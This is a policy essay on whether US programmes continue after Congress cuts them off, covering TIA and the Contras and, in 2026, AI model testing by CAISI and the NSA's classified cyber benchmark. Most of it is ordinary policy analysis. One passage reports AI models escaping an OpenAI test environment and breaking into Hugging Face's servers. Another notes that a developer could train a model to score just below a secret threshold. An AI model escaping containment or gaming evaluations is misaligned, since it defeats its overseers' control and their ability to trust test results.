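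The centre's legal authority had expired, but Congress had not barred the department from countering foreign propaganda or from paying the same people to do it. Rubio therefore went too far when he wrote that the centre "was supposed to be dead already", which implies that the department had evaded Congress's decision. Nightingale wrote that Congress had failed to renew the centre's funding, but the lapse was in its authority. R/FIMI is best classed as an open replacement, although it was not wholly separate from the centre, since the work stayed in the same department. If Congress had passed a funding ban with a successor clause, setting up R/FIMI would probably have been evasion.

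### Who wanted the work to continue

The two security programmes survived much better than the civilian offices. The Contras kept receiving supplies during the ban, and TSA moved from CAPPS II to Secure Flight without stopping development. Technology assessment in Congress largely disappeared for seven years, and the propaganda centre's replacement closed within months.

Much of this difference comes from who wanted the work done. Reagan's White House was determined to support the Contras. Congress wanted the government to check passengers against watch lists and objected mainly to the parts of CAPPS II that went further. TIA had users inside the intelligence agencies. OTA worked only for Congress, so when Congress lost interest, no other part of the government had a strong reason to rescue it.

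The Global Engagement Center helps separate these explanations because its legal position stayed the same while its political support changed. After December 2024 no law specifically authorised it, but the State Department under President Biden wanted to continue the work and found a place for it. Rubio opposed the work and ended it without new action by Congress. The office could also claim to serve national security because it countered Russian and Chinese propaganda, but this did not save it.

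Access to other funding also mattered. OTA depended on a single line in Congress's own budget. The White House could ask foreign governments and rich donors to fund the Contras, and ARDA could pay for TIA's tools from its existing secret budget. A security programme is more likely to have a second source of funds, but officials must still be willing to use it.

Secure Flight continued in public, so secrecy alone does not explain why some programmes survive after Congress cuts them off. Secrecy has a greater effect on oversight. GAO could test TSA's claims against documents and publish most of what it found, keeping only some sensitive details in a separate letter. For the Contras and for TIA, members of Congress outside a small group had to depend on leaks, press reports or officials willing to answer them. TIA had Congress's permission to continue, as Secure Flight did, but outsiders could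 check little of it, which made it more like the Contra operation.

These cases cannot show how often work survives a cut, because they are remembered for a controversy that came before or after it. Many other programmes may have lost their money and simply stopped, leaving journalists and historians little to write about. Leaving those out would make survival look too common. Others may have continued in secret and never been discovered, which would have the opposite effect, and it is impossible to say which matters more. The cases are also connected. Poindexter had a leading role in both the Contra operation and TIA, and Congress restricted TIA and CAPPS II in the same year, amid the same fears about terrorism and privacy. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every programme that Congress cut off over a given period and follow each one, including those that nobody tried to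 save.

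## How the United States now funds and runs AI evaluation

Two parts of the US government test frontier models, the most capable AI models that companies have released or are about to release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, tests them under voluntary agreements with their developers. Since June 2026 the NSA has had the central role in a second, classified process that deals only with how well a model can hack. Presidents and their appointees set up both, and Congress has so far done little except fund them.

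### CAISI and its changing names

The Biden administration founded the office as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

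President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the AI Safety Institute. That June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the new centre would help American companies innovate. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main job had hardly changed. It would still test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, negotiate voluntary agreements and help to write voluntary standards. Burkhardt (2025) confirmed in *NIST Announcements*, a presentation to NIST's advisory committee, that CAISI would stay within NIST and act as the industry's main contact in the government.

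The centre's work grew in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it can fail.

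Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

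By then the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name followed a wider change of vocabulary. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. (Most of the sources use the name CAISI, which is kept here.)

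A change in who supervises the centre may matter more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, reports critics' fears that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, because both officials spoke anonymously and had left the government. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

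### Ten million dollars and no law of its own

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST could give the centre less than that. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

No law had established CAISI by 25 June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

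Obernolte proposed an amendment raising his own figure from $20 million to $100 million a year, because he thought the centre would have too many duties for the smaller budget. He withdrew it after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but wanted to settle the number later. No further vote on the bill is known.

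Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would write CAISI into law, override many state AI laws and set safety provisions for frontier models. CAISI's legal status could then depend on a much harder argument about the powers of the states.

If the narrower bill passed, the executive branch could no longer abolish the centre on its own. But an authorisation does not provide money, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. The Science Committee's vote is better evidence of Congress's current attitude. Members disagreed about how much more money CAISI should get, but none voted against establishing it in law.

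The main spending bill for fiscal 2027, the House Committee on Appropriations' *H.R. 8845* (2026), would give NIST $1 billion for research and services. The committee approved it in May. The paragraphs on NIST do not mention CAISI or limit the testing of AI models. The committee reserved $274.6 million of the total for local projects listed in its report, and forbade NIST to move that money. CAISI would have to compete with NIST's other work for the remaining $725 million. At its current budget, it would need about 1.4 per cent of that.

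Appropriators can protect a programme by setting a minimum for its funding. Elsewhere in the same bill, the committee required that "not less than" $16.4 million go to enforcing trade rules against China. The NIST paragraphs set no such minimum for CAISI. Congress could also restrict CAISI outside those paragraphs. The TIA ban, for example, was in the general provisions of the 2004 defence act, separate from DARPA's own account.

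H.R. 8845 would let NIST keep its research money until it was spent, whereas DARPA's money expired after two years. If Congress simply gave CAISI nothing in a later year, NIST might still have old money it could lawfully use for the centre.

The full-year spending bills were running late by the summer. In August the Senate passed a temporary measure to fund the government until 11 December 2026, and the House passed one lasting until 4 December. Temporary funding usually keeps programmes near the previous year's level, and in November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

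### Why the NSA got the central role

The NSA became involved after AI models appeared that were very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic discovered that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. It delayed the public release and gave an early version to about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. A government agency with early access to such a model could find and fix flaws in its own networks, and could also learn how to break into other people's.

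In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* interpreted the White House's plans as a sign that the administration preferred the spy agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence, but thought Commerce should also have a role.

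Trump rejected an earlier order that month, hours before the signing ceremony, because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. It would have asked developers to give the government access 90 days before release. The revised version, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, his adviser David Sacks called the reduction a "game changer", since companies could take part without delaying their releases.

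### How a model becomes "covered"

The process begins with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests on which agencies can compare models. In section 3 of the order (Executive Office of the President, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A test might require a model to find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, but the real tasks are secret. The order does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

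The agencies then need to define the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a **covered frontier model**. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and other security officials. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, has a consulting role in designing the process but is not listed among the officials the NSA director must consult about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

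On a strict reading, the director's "determination" is only about where to set the threshold. Most commentators think it also includes the decision on each model. The two are hard to separate in practice, because whoever controls a secret test and its pass mark largely controls the result. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model was covered.

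A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe this as access 30 days before public release. If a company planned to release a covered model to banks and power companies on 31 March and to the public on 14 April, the government's access could start on 1 March, just over six weeks before the public's.

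Developers can choose whether to take part and give access to their models, but as Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, pointed out, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right in that the NSA can test any model it can buy or download, though it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. However, the order attaches no duties to the label and gives officials no power to block a release if a test goes badly.

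Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Officials could still use other laws, and ten days later they did. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by a non-profit group, notes that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, but companies had good reason to consider the episode when deciding that summer whether to join a "voluntary" programme.

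### A tester that also wants to use the models

The NSA has its own reasons for wanting early access. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

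Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cited a New York Times report that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos. NSA staff were using it to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

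Evaluating AI models gives the NSA an early look at tools it wants for its main job, so it has a reason to keep the work going that CAISI's staff do not share. If Congress closed CAISI, the government would lose a source of test results. If Congress stopped the NSA's evaluations, the agency would also lose its early look at these tools and would probably try to get them another way, as TIA's users in the intelligence agencies did.

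The Congressional Research Service warned that the programme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if the agencies defined "covered" too narrowly or if 30 days was too short to find the problems. In August the White House told developers that the pre-release programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An agency can still benchmark such a model once it is public, but by then attackers can download it too.

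### Who pays for the NSA's work

Congress did not pass a special appropriation for the order. Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to use money they already have or can get through the normal budget. The Congressional Research Service told members that the order left unclear how agencies would fund some of the new tasks or which agencies would do the technical work. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for a clearinghouse that the order required it to set up.

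The NSA's budget is classified, as ARDA's was when ARDA took over Basketball, so there is no public figure for what the NSA spends on testing AI models. A member of Congress can find CAISI's $10 million in public documents and propose to raise or remove it, but would first have to ask the intelligence or defence committees how much the NSA spends before proposing a cut to its testing.

Congress can more easily affect the Treasury's clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, which opened in July 2026 to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies that share such information rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official admitted that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Senate's temporary funding bill extended the protection, but the House's did not. Congress could therefore seriously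 weaken GOLD EAGLE without cutting its funding or voting against it, much as the Global Engagement Center lost its authority when an extension failed.

### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. The story relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). According to Gizmodo, the Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

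Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology.

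Budd's case for publishing was mostly about competition. Two of the CAISI evaluations he cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first found serious security weaknesses, and by publishing it CAISI warned American developers and businesses away from unsafe software. Such reports also showed how Chinese models compared with American ones. Budd also argued that companies and outside researchers learn from published tests and build better tests of their own.

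This part of his argument is hard to rebut. A general halt to publication covers both the details of how an unreleased American model breaks into computers and the flaws in a Chinese model that American companies already use. Fear of misuse is a much stronger reason to withhold the former than the latter.

In August Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. So there is good evidence that publication stopped. The claim that the White House ordered the halt comes from unnamed sources, although the timing is consistent with it and CAISI's staff had no obvious reason to stop on their own.

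NIST has continued other evaluation work. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that NIST had started a separate programme to compare how AI models perform in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Measuring performance on scientific tasks raises fewer security concerns than CAISI's work does.

### The framework that the White House kept private

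Executive Order 14409 classified the benchmark but not the voluntary framework. The framework was supposed to explain how developers could submit models, how the government would protect the companies' secrets and how the two sides would choose trusted partners. Many people outside the government therefore expected to read it.

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an unnamed White House official who said the administration would not "broadcast" documents to the world merely because they were unclassified. The next day, officials went through the text with a group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details.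 Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to this arrangement. Smaller AI companies were unhappy because they did not know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to the strongest ones. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September, after the agencies had produced nothing. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

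On 30 October, the government refused to release the records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite an agreement it had made with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which examined the letter and the accompanying list of records, reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

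The list is still useful, because it gives each record's date and a short description:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026.
- Another 28 records, mostly e-mails to AI companies, identify trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.
- The last record is a draft of an executive order dated 24 May. The government offered it as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

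The e-mails are the best public evidence that the programme is more than a plan. Kosiba's remarks in August left it unclear whether the programme was fully running. The list shows that officials were approving partners in June, five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern how they chose them.

Protect Democracy complained that the government had never named a law authorising the review framework. When the group asked for the legal basis, officials pointed to a draft of the President's order. This suggests that no statute specifically provides for the reviews, so there may be no law that Congress could repeal to end them. That would not make the programme illegal, since a President can tell agencies to use powers they already have, and companies can agree to share their products.

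### The arguments for and against secrecy

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. Merve Hickok, who runs a policy research centre, strongly opposes the order but acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classifying the tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer who knew the tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

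To justify withholding the other records, the government also argued that releasing them could gravely damage national security, and that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed legal protection for lawyers' advice and for discussions before a decision. In August, defenders of the secrecy had said that the framework was still changing.

These reasons vary in strength. A list of companies that hold an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability would be valuable to thieves, which is a real reason not to publish it. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how a developer applies for a review or how long the government may keep its copy of a model. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that he could accept a classified benchmark but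 saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The national-security claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption that the government cited applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or its text may include secret details about the benchmark. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

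Protect Democracy's main objection is that secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money, and a company that doesn't get it cannot find out why or challenge the decision. The group goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), writing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order does not give the executive branch that power, but the fear is understandable after the export-control directive of June. The public evidence does not show that officials have favoured anyone.

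The complaint also contrasts the government's silence with how OpenAI handled an accident. In July 2026, AI models escaped from an internal test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity. Outsiders could study the failure within about six weeks, but they could not tell whether the government's reviews would test for anything like it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI was explaining an incident that had already become public, whereas the NSA is testing models for abilities that attackers may not know about. Still, OpenAI's report shows that an organisation can publish a good deal about dangerous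 behaviour without waiting years.

Congress has few formal means of following the NSA's reviews. As Hickok noted, Trump did not require unclassified reports to Congress or give GAO a role in checking the process. The committees that oversee the NSA may have received secret briefings. Trahan, whose draft bill with Obernolte deals with the safety of the same models, in August called it "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the framework's release.

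## Whether a defunded AI programme could continue in the same way

There is no defunded AI programme to study, so the best alternative is to work out what allowed the TIA prototype to continue as Basketball, and whether a defunded AI programme would be in the same position.

### The five conditions that kept Basketball going

1. The law that cut off TIA contained an exception, so part of the work could legally continue.
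2. A second sponsor, ARDA, wanted the work and had its own money.
3. A contractor, Hicks & Associates, still had the staff and the software and could go on building the prototype for whoever paid.
4. The product was useful in secret. Analysts could search records with it without the public, or the people in the records, knowing.
5. Few outsiders could see what was going on, so Congress as a whole had no occasion to vote again.

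The sponsor was probably the most important of these. The Contra operation went on for about two years without an exception that covered it, and Secure Flight continued openly, but both had funding and officials who wanted the work done. An exception mainly determines whether continuing is legal. A contractor makes it quicker, because the new sponsor does not have to start again.

Secrecy may also have made the NSA more comfortable with the work. A former official told Government Executive that Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, avoided any public link with TIA because he feared that Poindexter's research would lead people to ask what the NSA was doing. This is one unnamed person's guess about Hayden's motives, but it fits his behaviour, since the NSA took part in the test network and Hayden kept quiet about it when TIA came under attack.

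AI programmes that a legislature might defund do three jobs. **Evaluation** is the testing that CAISI and the NSA do. An **audit** checks whether a company or agency follows the rules that apply to it. **Monitoring** collects data on how people use AI, or on who has the computing power to build it.

| Condition | Evaluation | Audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the law | Plausible for tests of hacking and weapons risks | Unlikely for audits of companies | Plausible for foreign intelligence |
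| Second sponsor with money | The NSA and several departments | Few agencies would want the job | Intelligence agencies |
| Contractor holding the work | Benchmark companies and defence research centres | Private auditors, if companies let them in | Cloud and AI companies, which hold the records |
| Useful in secret | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| Little outside visibility | Only for models already released | No, because the audited company knows | Yes, especially for the people whose data is collected |

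The first row is guesswork, since it depends on what a future Congress would write. In 2003 the conferees made an exception for foreign intelligence and military operations, and a Congress defunding an AI programme would probably be most reluctant to stop the same kinds of work.

### Who could take over the testing

Another sponsor could easily afford CAISI's work. The centre's limit for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, about half the $19 million that National Journal reported for the single contract to build TIA's prototype. The comparison is rough because CAISI's sum is for one year and the contract probably covered more than one, but a dollar bought considerably more in 2002. ARDA, a small office, was already spending about $18 million a year on its own data-mining programme when it took over Basketball.

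Expertise would be harder to find than money. In June 2026, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* assessed the three agencies that Trump had told to develop the classified benchmark. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury understood threats to banks but lacked the knowledge to lead a government-wide effort on AI. The NSA had mostly escaped the staff cuts, although the administration had purged its leadership the year before. Of the three, the NSA looks by far the most capable of taking over CAISI's tests of hacking ability.

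It is a less obvious home for the rest. According to NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations also cover biosecurity and chemical weapons. Other departments have more experience of these, and some already help with the testing. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article, describes a CAISI-run group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. If Congress closed CAISI, officials at several possible sponsors would already know its methods and each other. ARDA's staff had similar contacts with Poindexter's office before they took over its projects.

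Outside organisations also hold some of the work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions, which cover topics such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Of the about 30 frontier models Scale tested, the best got roughly 67 per cent of the questions right. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

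The partnership began in February 2025 and has continued through two changes in the centre's name. Under this cooperative research agreement, the government can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner. Scale would therefore lose no fee under the agreement if CAISI closed, whereas Hicks & Associates needed a new sponsor to keep its team together. Scale could immediately offer DualChem to another agency. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

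A civilian AI programme that lost its funding could also continue at a defence research centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, independently check the government's AI testing to make the NSA's process more credible. These centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The same features would make them a convenient place to continue a defunded programme.

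### What developers would know

Before a company releases a model, nobody else has a copy, so a government tester needs the company to deliver the model or open an account on its servers. The company's lawyers, engineers and security staff will therefore know about the testing, and the company can refuse it. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reported that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been "renegotiated" to suit the Trump administration, so the companies had to consent again when the government's aims changed.

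The biggest difference between evaluation and TIA is that testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. ARDA could work on a search tool without the agreement of airlines or phone companies. Basketball's subcontractors knew about the project but had a financial reason to protect it, because the new sponsor was paying them. A large AI developer does not depend on fees from the government's testers. If the NSA asked for an unreleased model after Congress had banned such tests, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to ask whether the request was legal.

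A developer that knew about banned testing would not necessarily report it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading companies benefit from cooperating with the White House, because a system of approved partners helps them keep out competitors. They also have reason to fear the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that, two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied, although it had planned to make the model widely available.

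But OpenAI, though it cooperated under government pressure, also told the public about the request. It mentioned it in its announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the limited launch was "bad news". If a secret testing programme involved several developers, any of them could therefore expose it at any time, especially one that felt the government was favouring a rival.

The risk largely disappears once a model is public. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A tester could download it without Z.ai finding out. An agency could also buy ordinary access to a closed model through a contractor, although the developer might notice unusual requests. Secret testing of released models could continue much as Basketball did, but it would come too late to give defenders a head start.

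### Audits that nobody can read

Suppose an AI company promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and a government auditor finds that it skipped the tests on its latest model. If the auditor publishes the finding, customers can buy from someone else, insurers can raise their prices and reporters can ask the company to explain. If the auditor keeps it secret, only the government can put pressure on the company.

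A confidential audit can still influence a company when the auditor has legal power. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, and banks take them seriously because regulators can restrict what a badly rated bank does. A defunded AI audit would rarely have such backing. An agency that took over the work informally would have no clear power to demand the company's records, and a company that disliked the audit could stop cooperating.

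Standards lose even more of their value when they are classified, because a company cannot follow a safety standard that it is not allowed to read, and a customer cannot ask for a product that meets it. Hickok contrasts the NSA's classified threshold with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts or outside experts can eventually review. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify an AI system for their own use.

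Audits of the government's own AI are an exception. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes a 2026 presidential memorandum that requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems across the national security agencies. If a secret audit finds that a targeting system misidentifies vehicles, a commander can stop using it without the public hearing of the problem. Such audits could survive the closure of a civilian audit office. Audits of companies would be more likely to stop, or to pass to a private group that published its findings.

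### Why monitoring is closest to TIA

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, contained two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress. One set, a small example of monitoring, would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models.

If a later Congress funded a similar programme in the Commerce Department and then cut it off after complaints about privacy, an intelligence agency would still want the reports, for instance to find out whether a foreign military was building a model through a front company. The agency could use them for years without publishing anything. The reports would be more useful if the customer did not know about them, whereas an audit or a safety standard would lose most of its value if kept secret.

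A Congress worried about Americans' privacy might well ban the programme but exempt foreign intelligence, for the same reasons that the conferees did in 2003. Monitoring would also share TIA's problem of matching innocent people. A biology student who asks a chatbot about a virus, orders laboratory supplies and rents computing time might fit a pattern meant to find a bioterrorist.

Software for analysing such records is easy to copy. Government Executive reported that participants in TIA's test network tried out at least four dozen tools on real intelligence. Its sources suggested that, before Congress cut off the programme, the NSA had taken some of these tools and run them on its own data without telling Poindexter's staff. If an intelligence agency had already copied an AI monitoring tool, closing the office that developed it would not remove the copy.

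AI monitoring needs a steady supply of new records from companies, whereas much of TIA's research used data that agencies already held. Someone at each company would know about the monitoring, and the company might stop sending records once it no longer had to. But other surveillance laws let agencies demand some kinds of customer records and forbid the company to disclose the demand. Under those laws, a company could not warn the public as OpenAI did about GPT-5.6. Monitoring is therefore the most likely of the three kinds of programme to continue for long without most members of Congress noticing.

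### Secrecy without a vote

TIA may be the wrong model for AI, because American AI testing became more secret in 2026 without any vote to defund it. Presidents and their appointees can move a programme, rename it or stop it from publishing. They have less reason to evade a funding ban if they can get what they want before Congress passes one.

White House officials gained influence over CAISI in several steps. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In June Trump gave the NSA the central role in classified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's reporting,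 says Cairncross was one of the officials who then told CAISI to stop publishing. By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. That month Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

The change of name did not hide any of this. The Commerce Department announced Trump's order of 29 September on the new vocabulary, and anyone looking for CAISI could find it under its new name, which was not true of Basketball.

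This evidence shows a partial shift towards secrecy. Gizmodo reported that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally, and Reuters reported that it had a role in the new testing framework. A White House official said staff were transferred because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which is a believable reason for moving them closer to the President. Some public work also continued. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 must have come after the Journal reported the halt on publication, because Z.ai released the model a week after that report. DualChem followed in October. The halt may have applied mainly to the leading American models.

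Even so, the objection is largely right, because secret AI testing is much more likely to result from a President's decision than from officials evading a ban. Officials who continue a banned programme risk breaking the Antideficiency Act and facing questions from investigators. There is very little risk for a President who moves testing into a classified setting before any ban exists, provided that the agencies use their existing powers and money.

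If Congress removed CAISI's funding in 2027 and did nothing else, it would mainly end the part of the testing that it could see. The NSA could go on testing models for hacking ability without an exception, a new sponsor or a codename, because the cut would not cover the NSA's work.

The comparison with TIA would become useful again if Congress also tried to stop the NSA's tests. The agency would have strong reasons to look for an exception, and, as in 2003, most members would be unable to see the details or budget of the work they were trying to stop.

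The executive branch can also end testing. The Just Security article warns that many of Trump's initiatives begin with great publicity and then quietly die, and that the AI order could be one of them. No law requires the NSA to keep evaluating models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A programme that depends so heavily on one President's preferences might end before Congress could defund it.

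### Whether continuing would be wrong

Opponents of continuation can argue that a legislature's refusal to fund a programme must bind agencies regardless of the programme's merits. Controlling money is one of the few ways Congress can stop an executive that disagrees with it. If agencies could continue any programme they thought valuable, a refusal would stop only the programmes they didn't value. Continuation would also mislead voters. Ron Wyden told Government Executive in 2003 that TIA was "no more", and someone who believed him would have had no reason to ask their representative about it.

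One reply is that legislatures make mistakes. In *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) argued that stopping the research before anyone knew whether it worked was "an abdication of responsibility". They had a point about the research, since DARPA's tests with simulated data could have shown that the method failed. But they were giving the Senate a reason to vote differently before the final vote, and their argument gives an agency no right to ignore the result.

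A better reply is that a refusal by Congress can be narrower than it looks. In section 8131 Congress refused DARPA's programme but approved a secret one, so continuing the approved part complied with its decision. The principle that a refusal must bind therefore rules out evading Congress, but it is a weak objection to continuing work that Congress has authorised. It also does not apply to the NSA's current testing, which Congress has never refused.

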